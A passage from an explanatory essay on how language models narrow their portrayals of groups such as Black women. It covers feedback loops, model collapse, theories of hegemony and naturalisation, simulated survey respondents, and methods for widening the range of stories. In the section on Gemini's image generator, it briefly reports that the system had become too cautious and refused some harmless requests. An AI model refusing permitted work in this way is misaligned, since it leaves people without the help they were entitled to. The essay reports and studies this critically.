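Stronger sharpening can also keep an old portrayal dominant after human writers begin to use it less. Suppose the loop has settled, and human writers then cut their use of the common portrayal from 60 to 40 per cent. With a power of 2, the portrayal eventually falls to 25 per cent of new stories. With a power of 4, it stays at about 67 per cent, because the models still write it 95 per cent of the time. Bonil and colleagues worry that repeated portrayals leave no room for social change, and sharpening could have this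 effect even if nobody defends the old portrayal.

Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes similar lock-in elsewhere in culture. For example, computers still use a picture of a floppy disk to mean "save". Jansson also argues that language models now influence the culture that produced them by filtering and recombining information. Both this claim and the worked example are theoretical. In practice, developers filter their data, keep older text and train on many kinds of writing, and there are more than two ways to portray a group.

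### Model collapse

Variety can also disappear without sharpening. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models first lost rare material, and later their output barely resembled the original text. In one example, a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

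Chance explains part of this. If a plot has a share *p* of the stories that a model would write, the probability that it never appears in a sample of *n* stories is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A plot that appears in 1 per cent of stories has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a set of 100. If it is absent, a later model trained only on those stories can't learn it. With 1,000 stories, the chance falls to about 0.004 per cent. This kind of loss therefore threatens portrayals of small groups, about whom there are few stories, more than portrayals of large ones.

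Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept 10 per cent of the original text in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the earlier text with keeping all of it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new set as large as the first. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the next models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story, and by the eighth round one wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, predictions did not get worse.

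They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler kind of model, one that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If the first model's error is *c*, the error after *n* rounds is

- with replacement: *c* × *n*
- with accumulation: at most *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds 1.65*c*

The error grows without limit if each round's generated data replace the earlier data. If the new data are added to the earlier data instead, each round adds less error than the last because its data are a smaller part of the total.

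Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly remain. But avoiding collapse in this sense means only that the average error stays within a limit, and variety can still fall. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of faces, the models trained on all the accumulated data still produced both men and women, but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses. A Black heroine who paints boats might disappear in the same way while stories about Black women remained fluent and plentiful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories used in the language experiment, so it tested the value of keeping the first dataset, not of keeping human writing.

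*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) concludes more cautiously that accumulating too much generated data can still leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. The worked example includes new human stories in every round, so the rarer portrayal survives, though with a smaller share.

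### Knowledge collapse

Model collapse affects the models themselves, but Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) examines what people lose when they rely on models for information. Peterson simulated a community whose members could learn from the full range of knowledge or from a cheaper AI source that left out the extremes. In the main version, a 20 per cent discount on the AI source left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount did.

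The narrowing in this simulation comes from people's choices and can happen even if no model gets worse over time. Similarly, the common portrayal in the worked example approaches 100 per cent only when human writers change. A magazine editor may use a chatbot because it is cheaper than a novelist, even if the novelist would write something less familiar. The collapse is not inevitable, because Peterson's simulated people can also notice that unusual knowledge has become valuable and pay for it. But an editor has less reason to pay for unusual stories if readers don't know what they are missing.

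### Simulated discussions

In an October 2026 simulation, Grisold and Schneider used language models to play all the people in a group and studied how an assistant might shift the group's opinions. The groups discussed 50 controversial statements, including one on whether parents should have the right to genetically modify unborn children. In each of seven rounds, participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, gave a reason and heard from another participant. In most versions, they also heard from an assistant. Participants could remember their last four exchanges.

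The researchers compared the final ratings with those of groups that had no assistant. In mixed groups, an assistant told to be neutral and given no information about the user changed the average rating by 0.07 points. One told to disagree changed it by 0.12 points, or by 0.21 if it also had a profile of the user. The neutral assistant had a larger effect, 0.12 points, in groups of similar people.

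Grisold and Schneider suggest that a neutral assistant can interrupt the way like-minded people reinforce one another's views. Their main measure can't show this, because it records the size of a change but not its direction. Chance differences between two runs would also increase the measure, since it can't be negative. They present their conclusions as hypotheses to test with human participants.

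The simulation covers only part of the loop, since nobody trained new models on the discussions. If real groups behaved like the simulated ones, a class of pupils who all pictured Ghana the same way might be easier to influence than a class whose pictures varied more. A generated story could widen or narrow their picture, depending on whether it differed from what they already imagined.

### Observed changes

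Bestvater and colleagues counted words that language models favour, including "tapestry", "testament" and "vibrant", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. These words rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and were still at 26 in 2026. Generated pages may account for much of this increase, so it is weak evidence that people have changed how they write.

Speech is better evidence than writing that people imitate chatbots. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", had become more common in talks on academic YouTube channels after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that a chatbot helped to write. Adopting a chatbot's vocabulary also doesn't necessarily mean adopting its portrayal of a group, such as Black women.

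The earlier version of the review by Sourati and colleagues also cites observed declines in the variety of writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers. But Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of generated text on new web pages and how similar the pages were in style. They had only 33 monthly samples and a crude measure of style, based on three-character sequences, so they could have missed a modest effect.

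They did find that pages were more alike in meaning in months with more generated text, with a correlation of 0.47. This is not strong evidence that generated text caused the similarity, because its share rose through most of the period, and anything else that rose with it would also show a correlation. Their direct comparison is more useful. Generated or AI-assisted pages had an average similarity to one another of 0.070, against 0.053 for other pages, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The difference is small in absolute terms, and some of it may be because companies use chatbots for a narrower range of subjects, such as marketing.

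Generated pages also scored much higher for positive sentiment, averaging 0.70 against 0.34 for other pages. A web with more generated text may therefore contain more flattering portrayals, like the praise Ana receives. But the researchers did not examine how the pages portrayed any group.

In their review, Sourati and colleagues cite observational evidence that style has changed and experiments showing that models influence writers in the short term. They infer from separate findings that these effects feed into later models and compound over the years, and they acknowledge a lack of studies that follow people's thinking over time. To look for a similar effect on portrayals, researchers could count how often each plot appears in stories published before and after 2022, and check whether writers who use chatbots have moved faster than other writers towards the plots that models produce most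 often.

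## When a common portrayal is treated as truth

People in films often hang up the telephone without saying goodbye. Viewers don't conclude that real people do this, and a character who said goodbye wouldn't puzzle them. A portrayal can therefore be very common without anyone taking it for the truth. According to Bonil and colleagues, the harm arises when a portrayal becomes the only position from which stories represent a group, but they do not explain how a frequent and valid portrayal becomes the only one. Several writers on language and power have described steps that might lead to this.

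### Assumptions that nobody needs to state

A contestable portrayal is naturalised when it comes to look like a plain fact. Fairclough illustrates this with a transcript of two policemen questioning a woman who has come to report a rape. When she asks why she would frighten one of them, he replies, "you're female and you've probably got a hell of a temper". This answers her question only if listeners assume that women tend to have bad tempers. The other officer tells her that she wasn't frightened, because she is showing no signs of emotion, which follows only if fear always shows.

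Fairclough ranks such assumptions by how widely they are taken for granted. The one about women's tempers ranks fairly low, because the women's movement had made it easy to recognise as sexist. The one about fear ranks much higher, because it passes for ordinary knowledge of human nature. An assumption that every member of a community took as given would rank highest. He calls these assumptions ideological because they help to sustain relations of power, though they may also be true. Bonil and colleagues can therefore accept that Ana's story matches some women's lives and still object to its dominance.

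Ana's inherited strength is hard to place on this scale. Fairclough looks for ideology mainly in what texts leave unsaid, but Sabiá-2 wrote explicitly that Ana had her strength from ancestors who faced slavery. If the link were fully naturalised, a story could mention a strong Black woman and leave readers to infer where her strength came from. But writers sometimes state familiar ideas for emphasis.

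In Fairclough's account, naturalisation is strongest when one way of speaking dominates an institution and newcomers, meeting no alternative, learn its assumptions as part of the job. A trainee teacher, for instance, learns to see pupils as teachers do by learning to talk like a teacher. A pupil who learned to write short stories mainly from a chatbot might similarly come to think of the ancestors as part of the craft, like having a beginning and an end. A few novels on the same syllabus could prevent this.

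### Descriptions that make demands

In *Language, Semantics and Ideology*, Pêcheux discusses the saying "a French soldier does not retreat". It is worded as an observation, but it implies that a true French soldier must not retreat. People can also keep believing it however many soldiers retreat, by deciding that each of them was not a proper soldier. Pêcheux argues that ideology supplies what "everyone knows" about a soldier, a worker or a strike, and that it mixes what people are with what they ought to be.

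"Black women are strong" can work the same way. If a Black nurse admired for coping asks for a lighter week, her colleagues could revise their idea of Black women, or they could decide that she is letting herself down. The second response lets them keep the portrayal despite the evidence. Ana's story, however, describes only one woman, so a reader has to supply the general statement.

People may also change to fit how they are portrayed. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. People respond to the way others classify them, and their responses change what the classification describes. One of his examples was multiple personality. By his account, early patients in the 1970s had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and having many had become an expected symptom.

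If the nurse hides her exhaustion because people expect her to be strong, her colleagues see another Black woman who copes. The portrayal has become slightly more accurate, partly because of its own influence, so its accuracy is a poor defence of it. This feedback loop works through people's behaviour, unlike the loop in which published text becomes training data for later models. It is unknown whether generated stories contribute to the behavioural loop, and the ideal of the Strong Black Woman is much older than the models.

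A woman who doesn't fit the portrayal may struggle to make herself understood. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term hermeneutical injustice for cases where people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little say in society's shared concepts. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. Wood had no accepted name for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" when she applied for unemployment benefit, and the authorities refused her claim. Women who took up her case began to call such treatment "sexual harassment".

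A Black accountant who would rather paint boats is in a different position, because everyone already has the concept of a career change. Her difficulty would be that people apply it less readily to her than to Emily. Fricker's other main category, testimonial injustice, fits the nurse better. It occurs when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, as when a manager doesn't believe that a strong woman is tired.

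### Who decides what counts as true

In *Power/Knowledge*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault hypothesised that each society has a "regime of truth", made up of the kinds of discourse it accepts as true, its procedures for telling true statements from false ones, and the people it authorises to say which are which. He also hypothesised that in modern Western societies truth centres on scientific discourse, and that a few large institutions, such as universities, the army and the media, control most of the production of truth.

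On this view, people can come to treat a portrayal as true even if it becomes no more frequent. Readers don't usually treat a short story as a report on Black women, but they have a reason to take the same sentences as information if they appear in an interview transcript, a survey or a training manual. Whether a trusted institution presents Ana as a finding matters more than how often a model writes about her.

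### Why a portrayal is never the only one

In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (2001), the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe argue that a discourse can fix meanings only partly and that no discourse can permanently exclude every other interpretation. An earthquake, for example, happens whatever anybody thinks, but people can understand it as a natural event or as the wrath of God.

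Bonil and colleagues claim that a portrayal becomes the truth when it is the only one. This is hard to reconcile with Laclau and Mouffe's account of hegemony as the attempt to make one arrangement of meanings prevail while others remain possible. They write that if every meaning were completely fixed, there would be "nothing to hegemonize". If stories like Ana's were the only possible stories about Black women, the discourse would be closed and, in Laclau and Mouffe's sense, no longer hegemonic. The claim is easier to defend if "only" means the only portrayal that people accept without an explanation.

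For Laclau and Mouffe, hegemony also requires conflict. When officials reorganise a department to make it more efficient, they impose an order on its parts, but this is not hegemony because the new order does not have to overcome opposition. A model that portrays Black women as fighters and white women as seekers also imposes an order, but to call it hegemonic in their sense, a researcher would have to identify the rival portrayals it pushes aside.

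Their account helps explain how a story about resisting racism could serve a dominant discourse. They describe how Benjamin Disraeli, a Conservative politician in nineteenth-century Britain, sought to replace the division between rich and poor with "one nation" by absorbing popular demands separately, so that they no longer formed a single cause against the existing order. Something similar could happen to the language of Black political movements. Ana's story presents pride, power and resistance as features of her character, and nobody in the quoted passages demands a change in the law or in who owns what. This reading extends their argument, and a reader could equally find such a story politically encouraging.

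### Five tests

Together, these accounts suggest five ways to check whether people treat a portrayal as the truth, though none of the writers drew up this list.

| Test | Idea behind it | Evidence on the stories about Black and white women |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the portrayal's share? | Repetition makes a portrayal familiar | Rough descriptions, no usable figure |
| Do other portrayals appear without a special request? | Newcomers who meet no alternatives take the norm for granted | Some do, but their frequency is unknown |
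| Do other portrayals come with an explanation? | What is self-evident needs no reason | A few suggestive passages |
| Do readers find other portrayals implausible? | People dismiss exceptions or doubt the speaker | None |
| Does anyone use the portrayal as fact? | Institutions give some statements the status of truth | None for the stories, some for simulated people |

A portrayal can be common without being treated as truth. Film characters very often hang up without saying goodbye, but viewers do not find it implausible when a character says it.

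In the study of 2,100 stories, Black women were the heroines of 98 per cent of the stories in the "social overcoming" cluster. Without the size of the cluster, readers cannot tell what share of the stories about Black women had this plot. If the cluster contained 200 stories, 196 of them would be about Black women, or 19 per cent of the roughly 1,050 stories about Black women in the study. If it contained 900, the share would be 84 per cent.

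The chance of seeing an alternative portrayal also depends on how many stories a person reads. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's stories about Black women have an unusual plot. A pupil who asks for one story has a 1 in 20 chance of getting such a plot. If 30 pupils each ask for one story, the probability that at least one pupil gets an unusual plot is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. If the pupils read their stories aloud, the class would probably learn that other plots are possible, but most pupils would not learn this from their own story.

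Two passages that Bonil and colleagues quote hint that the stories give more reasons for a Black heroine's ambition than for a white heroine's. Emily leaves her office because she wants "to do something that made her happy", and her own happiness is apparently a sufficient reason. In *The Journey of Amina*, a Black heroine leaves her village to work as a tailor in Lagos. She too wants to make something of herself, but she also wants to show her younger cousins and the village girls that the world has room for their ambitions, so her ambition also serves others. To find out whether this difference is typical, researchers could collect stories in which Black and white heroines make the same choice, such as giving up accountancy to paint, and count the reasons given for it.

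For the fourth test, they could change only the heroine's race in one of those stories and ask readers how believable the story is and whether its author seems to be making a point. The experiments on generated text and pictures did not include these questions.

### When invented people stand in for real ones

Some researchers and companies use language models to simulate the people they would otherwise interview. A model that answers a survey as a Black woman is still making up a character, but its users record the answer as a survey result.

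Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared answers from four 2023 language models, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 people in the United States. They studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The prompts told each model to speak from the perspective of a group member, such as a woman living in America. Members of each group answered the same questions, and non-members answered as they imagined a member would. For each group, the researchers collected 100 answers from each model, 100 from members and 100 from non-members.

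Researchers expected the models to sound more like outsiders imagining a group than like its members. Web pages seldom record their authors' identities, so the writer who used a phrase such as "a blind person" in the training text may well be sighted. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the images of crowds at the border.

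Wang and colleagues asked four models what it is like to belong to various groups in America today, then made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures for each model. When the models answered as a white person, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to white people's own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same pattern appeared in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers suggest that white people rarely remark on their own race, so much of the text that mentions whiteness comes from others.

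Wang and colleagues do not single out Black women as one of the groups models misportray most. This counts somewhat against the view that models write Black women as white people imagine them, though survey answers may differ from short stories in this respect. The label itself still seems to have affected the answers. When the researchers gave a model a typically Black name instead of the words "Black woman" or "Black man", its answers usually moved closer to what Black participants had written. When asked to comment on a friend's social media post, GPT-4 opened with phrases like "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a white man.

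The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on a rating scale. Part of the difference from people may come from the scoring, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models'. But direct comparisons of the texts also showed less variety in the models' answers. When writing about being non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one participant said that either "he" or "they" was fine.

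Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, its answers turned to nonsense but were still less varied than people's by three of the four measures. Wang and colleagues expect both faults to persist as long as developers train models to predict ordinary web text, but they tested only models from 2023.

An invented example shows how a portrayal could come to be treated as fact. A hospital wants to know whether Black nurses need more rest days, so it questions 100 simulated nurses, and 90 of them reply that they draw strength from their community and can manage. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 simulated nurses it falls to about 0.6 points, which looks very precise. But the margin covers only the error in estimating how often the model gives that answer. More simulated answers would not bring the figure closer to what real nurses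 would say, and a manager who saw "90 per cent" in a report might not know that no nurse had been asked.

Simulated asylum interviews raise a similar concern. In October 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had completed a pilot in which immigration officers practised interviewing refugees played by generative AI. Nguyen and colleagues worry that such characters could misrepresent real refugees and reinforce ideas about which immigrants are worthy. They did not examine the pilot's interviews, so the interviews would still need to be checked for these problems.

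The officers are newcomers learning an institution's norms, and Fairclough expects naturalisation to be strongest in that situation. If every practice refugee described persecution in the same order and with the same visible distress, an officer might later doubt a real applicant who laughed nervously or began in the middle of the story. The policeman who thought that fear always shows made a similar mistake. However, human actors following a script could give officers the same expectations, so a fair evaluation would compare the two kinds of practice and then test how officers judge real accounts.

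### Other stories on request

A model will usually write a story about a Black accountant who paints boats if someone asks for one, so the claim that Ana's position is the only one available is not literally true. Bonil and colleagues could answer that most people keep whatever they get by default.

Defaults strongly affect what people choose in some other settings. Madrian and Shea reported in 2001 that after one American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of those hired shortly before the change, though both groups were free to choose. But arranging a pension is tedious, and people who ask for a story may be more particular about what they get. Chat records could show how often users who receive a story like Ana's ask for a different kind, and which kind.

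Being able to request other stories also helps only people who know what to request. A pupil who has never pictured a Black woman as a bored accountant is unlikely to ask for one. She could ask for something less predictable, but then what she gets depends on the model. The objection therefore gives strong reason to think the other stories are possible, but much less reason to think many people will see them.

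### Regularity without consent

Gramsci's hegemony works through institutions and people's consent, and a model's output contains neither. A model that nobody uses could still produce eighty-two similar stories. Hegemony can exist only among the people around a model, so Bonil and colleagues misplace it when they write that a hegemonic discourse is operating "in these models".

A defender could point to the schools that adopt chatbots and the websites that publish their stories. Consent also doesn't require belief. Fairclough observes that people can occupy roles whose assumptions conflict with their own opinions without noticing. A teacher might believe that Black women lead many kinds of lives and still hand out Ana's story as a model answer every year. But if such conduct counts as consent, researchers have to study which stories teachers choose, which they mark down, and which editors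 send back. The stories alone support the more modest claim that models reproduce a portrayal that may be hegemonic in the society that uses them.

### What would refute the claim

Calling a portrayal hegemonic would be meaningless if every dominant portrayal qualified. This is a real risk because the theories disagree about what opposition means. Fairclough considers a portrayal most naturalised when nobody seriously challenges it, whereas Laclau and Mouffe hold that hegemony exists only where there are opponents to overcome. An analyst who borrowed from both could treat silence as proof that the portrayal had become common sense, and protest as proof of a hegemonic struggle. Researchers therefore need to say beforehand whether they expect to find silence or protest.

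An experiment with readers could give stronger evidence of whether they treat a portrayal as truth. Suppose Brazilian readers rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how odd they find stories about a woman who gives up accountancy to paint. The stories differ only in her race. The researchers decide beforehand that a gap of less than 0.2 points would be too small to matter. If the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls within that limit, these readers accept the Black painter as easily as the white one. The portrayal of Black women as fighters would then not be hegemonic among them, even if a model produced it nine times out of ten. A statistically insignificant gap would not be enough to show this, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

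If readers did find the Black painter odder, the researchers would still have to ask whether chatbots contributed. People who never use chatbots might find her just as odd. The portrayal would then be hegemonic, but the experiment would give no evidence that the models had made it more so.

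## Attempts to widen the range of portrayals

A pupil who is tired of stories like Ana's can word the request differently, and a developer can change how the model is trained or what text it learns from. Rewording the request takes the least effort, and it works even on models whose inner workings are secret.

### Asking a model to find its own bias

Bonil and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to remove the bias it had found in its story about Amina, the tailor in Lagos. The model had flagged, among other things, the contrast between the "bustling city" and the village's "dusty roads", which might imply that cities are better. In the new version, Amina leaves her "small village" for "the city". The model flagged this wording too, because it might suggest a bias against rural life.

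The rewrite was also duller. It changed Amina's work from "stitching together pieces of other people's dreams" to "crafting garments for others". But it kept the sentence about setting an example for the village girls word for word, although that sense of duty to a community is part of the pattern Bonil and colleagues criticise.

However, the test was hard to pass. The researchers object to repetition across stories, but their request included only one story and did not mention race. A fairer request would include twenty stories, half of them about white heroines, and ask how the two groups differ.

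A 2026 model might well do better, since newer models are much better at analysing text, but researchers do not appear to have repeated the test with one. The models in *StereoTales* wrote stereotyped characters even though they could recognise stereotypes in test questions. Better criticism will widen the range of stories only if somebody uses it to choose or rewrite them.

### Telling a model what it has written

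*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) presents Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation (BAME), a method that gives a model information about many stories at once. The researchers asked three models for 24 stories about meeting professionals in each of 25 occupational groups. They counted the characters' genders and ethnicities, reported the totals to the model and asked it to explain them. Claude, for example, attributed its many white and Asian managers to Western media and literature. The researchers then asked for 24 new stories with equal shares of each gender and ethnicity, and included the explanation in the prompt.

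They compared it with a plain request for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders". The table gives the percentage of occupational groups in which the model wrote exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | No request for balance | Plain request | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

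The explanation worked better than the plain request only for Claude. The measure is strict, since a result of 13 women and 11 men counts as a failure. All three models were also close to an even split overall from the start.

Ethnicity was less balanced at first, with too many characters of Asian or Pacific descent and too few of African or Hispanic descent. Dimgba and colleagues measured the imbalance as

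distance = ½ Σᵢ |*o*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|

where *o*ᵢ is a group's share of the characters and *t*ᵢ is its target, 25 per cent for each of four groups. The result is the share of characters who would have to change group to reach the target. For GPT-4 Turbo it fell from 23.5 to 20.3 per cent, or by less than one character in a batch of 24.

The changes were larger for combinations of ethnicity and gender. In Llama's stories, the most over-represented combination fell from 1.8 times its target share to 1.3 times. But the prompt with the explanation also asked for balanced "genders within each ethnicity", and the plain request did not. Those extra words may account for some of the improvement.

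BAME also captures little about plot. A model could write equal numbers of Black and white engineers and still write every Black engineer as someone who inherits a struggle. The stories were too short to show whether this happened, because models wrote only one to three sentences per story when asked for 24 at once, compared with more than 800 words when asked for one. Dimgba and colleagues did notice that the words Claude commonly used for characters of Asian or Pacific descent shifted from "patient" and "explained" to "optimized" and "led".

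### Asking for several stories

Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompt called Verbalized Sampling to counteract the narrowing that they traced to raters' preference for familiar text. It asks the model for five responses, each with a probability, and can ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that post-training pushes a model towards the most typical answer to any request, so a model asked for one story gives the stock story, but a model asked for a range of stories with probabilities gives a range.

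The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match the ones the software uses to draw tokens, but they can still be informative. When asked to name a US state with an ordinary prompt, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

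In creative writing, the method raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Human ratings rose by about a quarter, and more capable models benefited more. The main drawback was that quality fell with too many responses per prompt.

These were poems, stories and jokes in general, not portrayals of particular groups. The example of the states suggests that the method would widen portrayals only to roughly the range found in human writing. In the invented case where training raises the struggle plot from 50 to 87 per cent of stories about Black women, full recovery would bring it back to 50. Asking for improbable stories could go further, but some stories are rare because they are insulting or make no sense.

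Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for all the answers worked about as well or better. On a set of simple questions, with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8 per cent of the possible answers when asked for all of them and 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. *PRISM* (2026) argues that existing methods rarely let users get variety on demand, although Zhang and colleagues could adjust it by changing the probability limit.

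Peter and colleagues told four commercial models to brainstorm solutions to climate change that were as different as possible, and then to answer the original question. Renewable energy no longer appeared in nearly every final answer, and alternative economic systems appeared slightly more often. But most prompts still produced almost no mention of alternative economic systems, and clean transport became rarer. If stories respond in the same way, brainstorming might make common features such as ancestors less frequent without adding many rare ones such as accountants.

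More detailed prompts don't reliably help either. Rathore compared a bare request for a story from an Indian tradition with one that supplied details, such as a hero's vow to protect cattle. The details made the stories slightly less similar to authentic Rajasthani and Tamil texts, but slightly more similar to Bengali ones. Rathore also cites a larger study of values, which found that giving recent GPT-4 models a national identity brought their answers closer to survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. For some of the others, the answers became less accurate.

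All these methods help only people who think to use them.

### Changing the model

Peter and colleagues also tested ClimateGPT, a model trained specially on climate questions. It kept more variety than the general assistants, and its mix of topics was closest to that of the base models, though it too mentioned some topics much less often. The researchers conclude that many specialised models would preserve more perspectives than a few general ones. This is a lot to infer from one specialised model. ClimateGPT dates from 2024, and its age or its starting model might explain part of the difference.

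Pluralistic alignment is a broader approach, which aims to make models reflect people's differing values instead of an average preference. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions in 2024:

- Overton pluralism means that a model's answers cover the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that are acceptable in politics at a given time.
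- Steerable pluralism means that a model can adopt a particular perspective on request.
- Distributional pluralism means that a model gives different answers in the same proportions as some population does.

These goals suit opinions better than stories. One answer can set out four views on immigration, but one short story can't easily follow four plots, so covering them takes several stories. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that researchers score the whole set of answers, which no single user sees. Even if a model matched the range of Brazilian fiction perfectly, a pupil who asked for one story would probably still get a common plot.

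*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a claim that a model is pluralistic can be tested only if it specifies whose views count, such as those of a country or of one group within it. A model's stories about Black women, for example, could be compared with what Brazilians write or with what Black Brazilian women write. The two might differ a good deal, as with the self-descriptions in *Marked Personas*.

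Few researchers have trained models to match a range of human values, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). One method combines separate models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, and weights each by its community's share of the population. This only works if each model represents its community well, which is difficult to check. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) builds on evidence that models keep more variety if developers train them on samples from widely spread distributions. In principle, developers could train models on stories by Black women in the same way, to teach them many different plots rather than one better plot.

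### Knowledge that models do not use

Adding more text by and about a group may not be enough to widen how models portray it. For *TALES*, Bhagat and colleagues asked 108 people from 71 places in India to check 540 stories written by six models. Each story was set in a place that its reader knew. The readers found at least one misrepresentation in 88 per cent of the stories, and more than five per story on average. They marked grammatical mistakes as well as clichés and inaccurate customs, so the 88 per cent overstates the cultural errors. One story from an earlier stage of the project gave a temple priest a Christian title and name, Father Thomas.

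The researchers turned these errors into 1,683 questions, such as where in Manipur a particular statue stands. On average, the models answered 77 per cent of the English questions correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 76 per cent on questions based on errors in its own English stories, so when asked directly, it could answer correctly about many things it had misrepresented in the stories.

Direct questions are easier, partly because they draw attention to the relevant fact, and a model can guess some true-or-false answers correctly. Even so, the gap suggests that adding facts to the training text would leave many of the errors uncorrected. Extra text would probably help more in Indian languages, where the models answered only 60 per cent of the questions correctly.

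Stories can avoid errors by leaving out details. Llama 3.3's stories had the fewest misrepresentations, at 3.5 each, but also the fewest culturally specific details, at 46. But stories can also be detailed and have few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories had 87 details and only 3.9 misrepresentations, and readers found them the easiest to relate to.

*TALES* mainly measures accuracy, and an accurate story can still repeat a familiar plot. But the finding probably applies to plots too, since a model can usually write about a Black accountant who paints boats if a user asks.

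### Deciding which differences matter

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that "diversity" means little until the people concerned decide which differences they care about. In this proposal, they choose a set of features and score each story from 0 to 1 on each feature. A model's average scores are its default. The deviance of a story *y* is its typical distance from that default:

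deviance(*y*) = √[(1/*n*) Σᵢ (αᵢ(*y*) − ᾱᵢ)²]

where αᵢ(*y*) is the story's score on feature *i*, ᾱᵢ is the model's average score and *n* is the number of features.

Rios-Sialer tried this with 201 love stories that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, wrote about a nurse. The average scores were 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse, 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0 for a same-sex couple. The formula gives a story about a woman and her boyfriend a deviance of 0.14, and one about a man and his husband a deviance of 0.93. When Rios-Sialer made the stories begin with "the nurse and his partner", the same-sex score rose to 0.20. In some of these stories, the model still made the nurse a woman by treating "his partner" as the nurse.

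The method makes people's choices explicit but doesn't settle their disagreements. Scoring only whether the nurse was kind would have revealed nothing about gender. High deviance isn't always good, and Rios-Sialer accepts that some narrowing, such as making toxic answers rarer, is desirable. The experiment measures the default without changing it, and Rios-Sialer leaves it to others to develop training methods that would widen the range.

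### When a correction misfires

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Users had posted pictures it made of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of non-white American founding fathers. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, wrote that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore pictures of people that August.

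Image generators tended to show a narrow range of people, for example by depicting financial managers as white men, and Google's aim of widening that range was reasonable. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan pointed out that someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want to see a variety of people. But the same adjustment makes a picture of a German soldier in 1943 less accurate.

Dhingra describes variety as desirable when the aim is fair representation but a fault when a request has a factual answer, so improving a model for one purpose can make it worse for another. The Gemini pictures sacrificed accuracy for variety. Similarly, neutral pronouns in animal stories may have avoided one kind of bias but left fewer female characters.

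Correcting stories could also go wrong. If a developer made a model write fewer stories about ancestors, a user who wanted one for Black History Month might get a story about a beach house. The correction should depend on whether the user has left the plot open.

### Who should set the range

Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never wrote a male nurse unless prompted. To say how often it should, someone has to choose a standard.

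One option is to match portrayals to population statistics. About one in eight American nurses is a man, so one in eight fictional nurses could be too. This is easy to defend as realistic, but *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises three problems. It is unclear which population to use, the figures may reflect past discrimination, and they change over time. Fiction has also never tried to match a census, and there are no statistics on how many Black women's lives could be told as a story about starting over.

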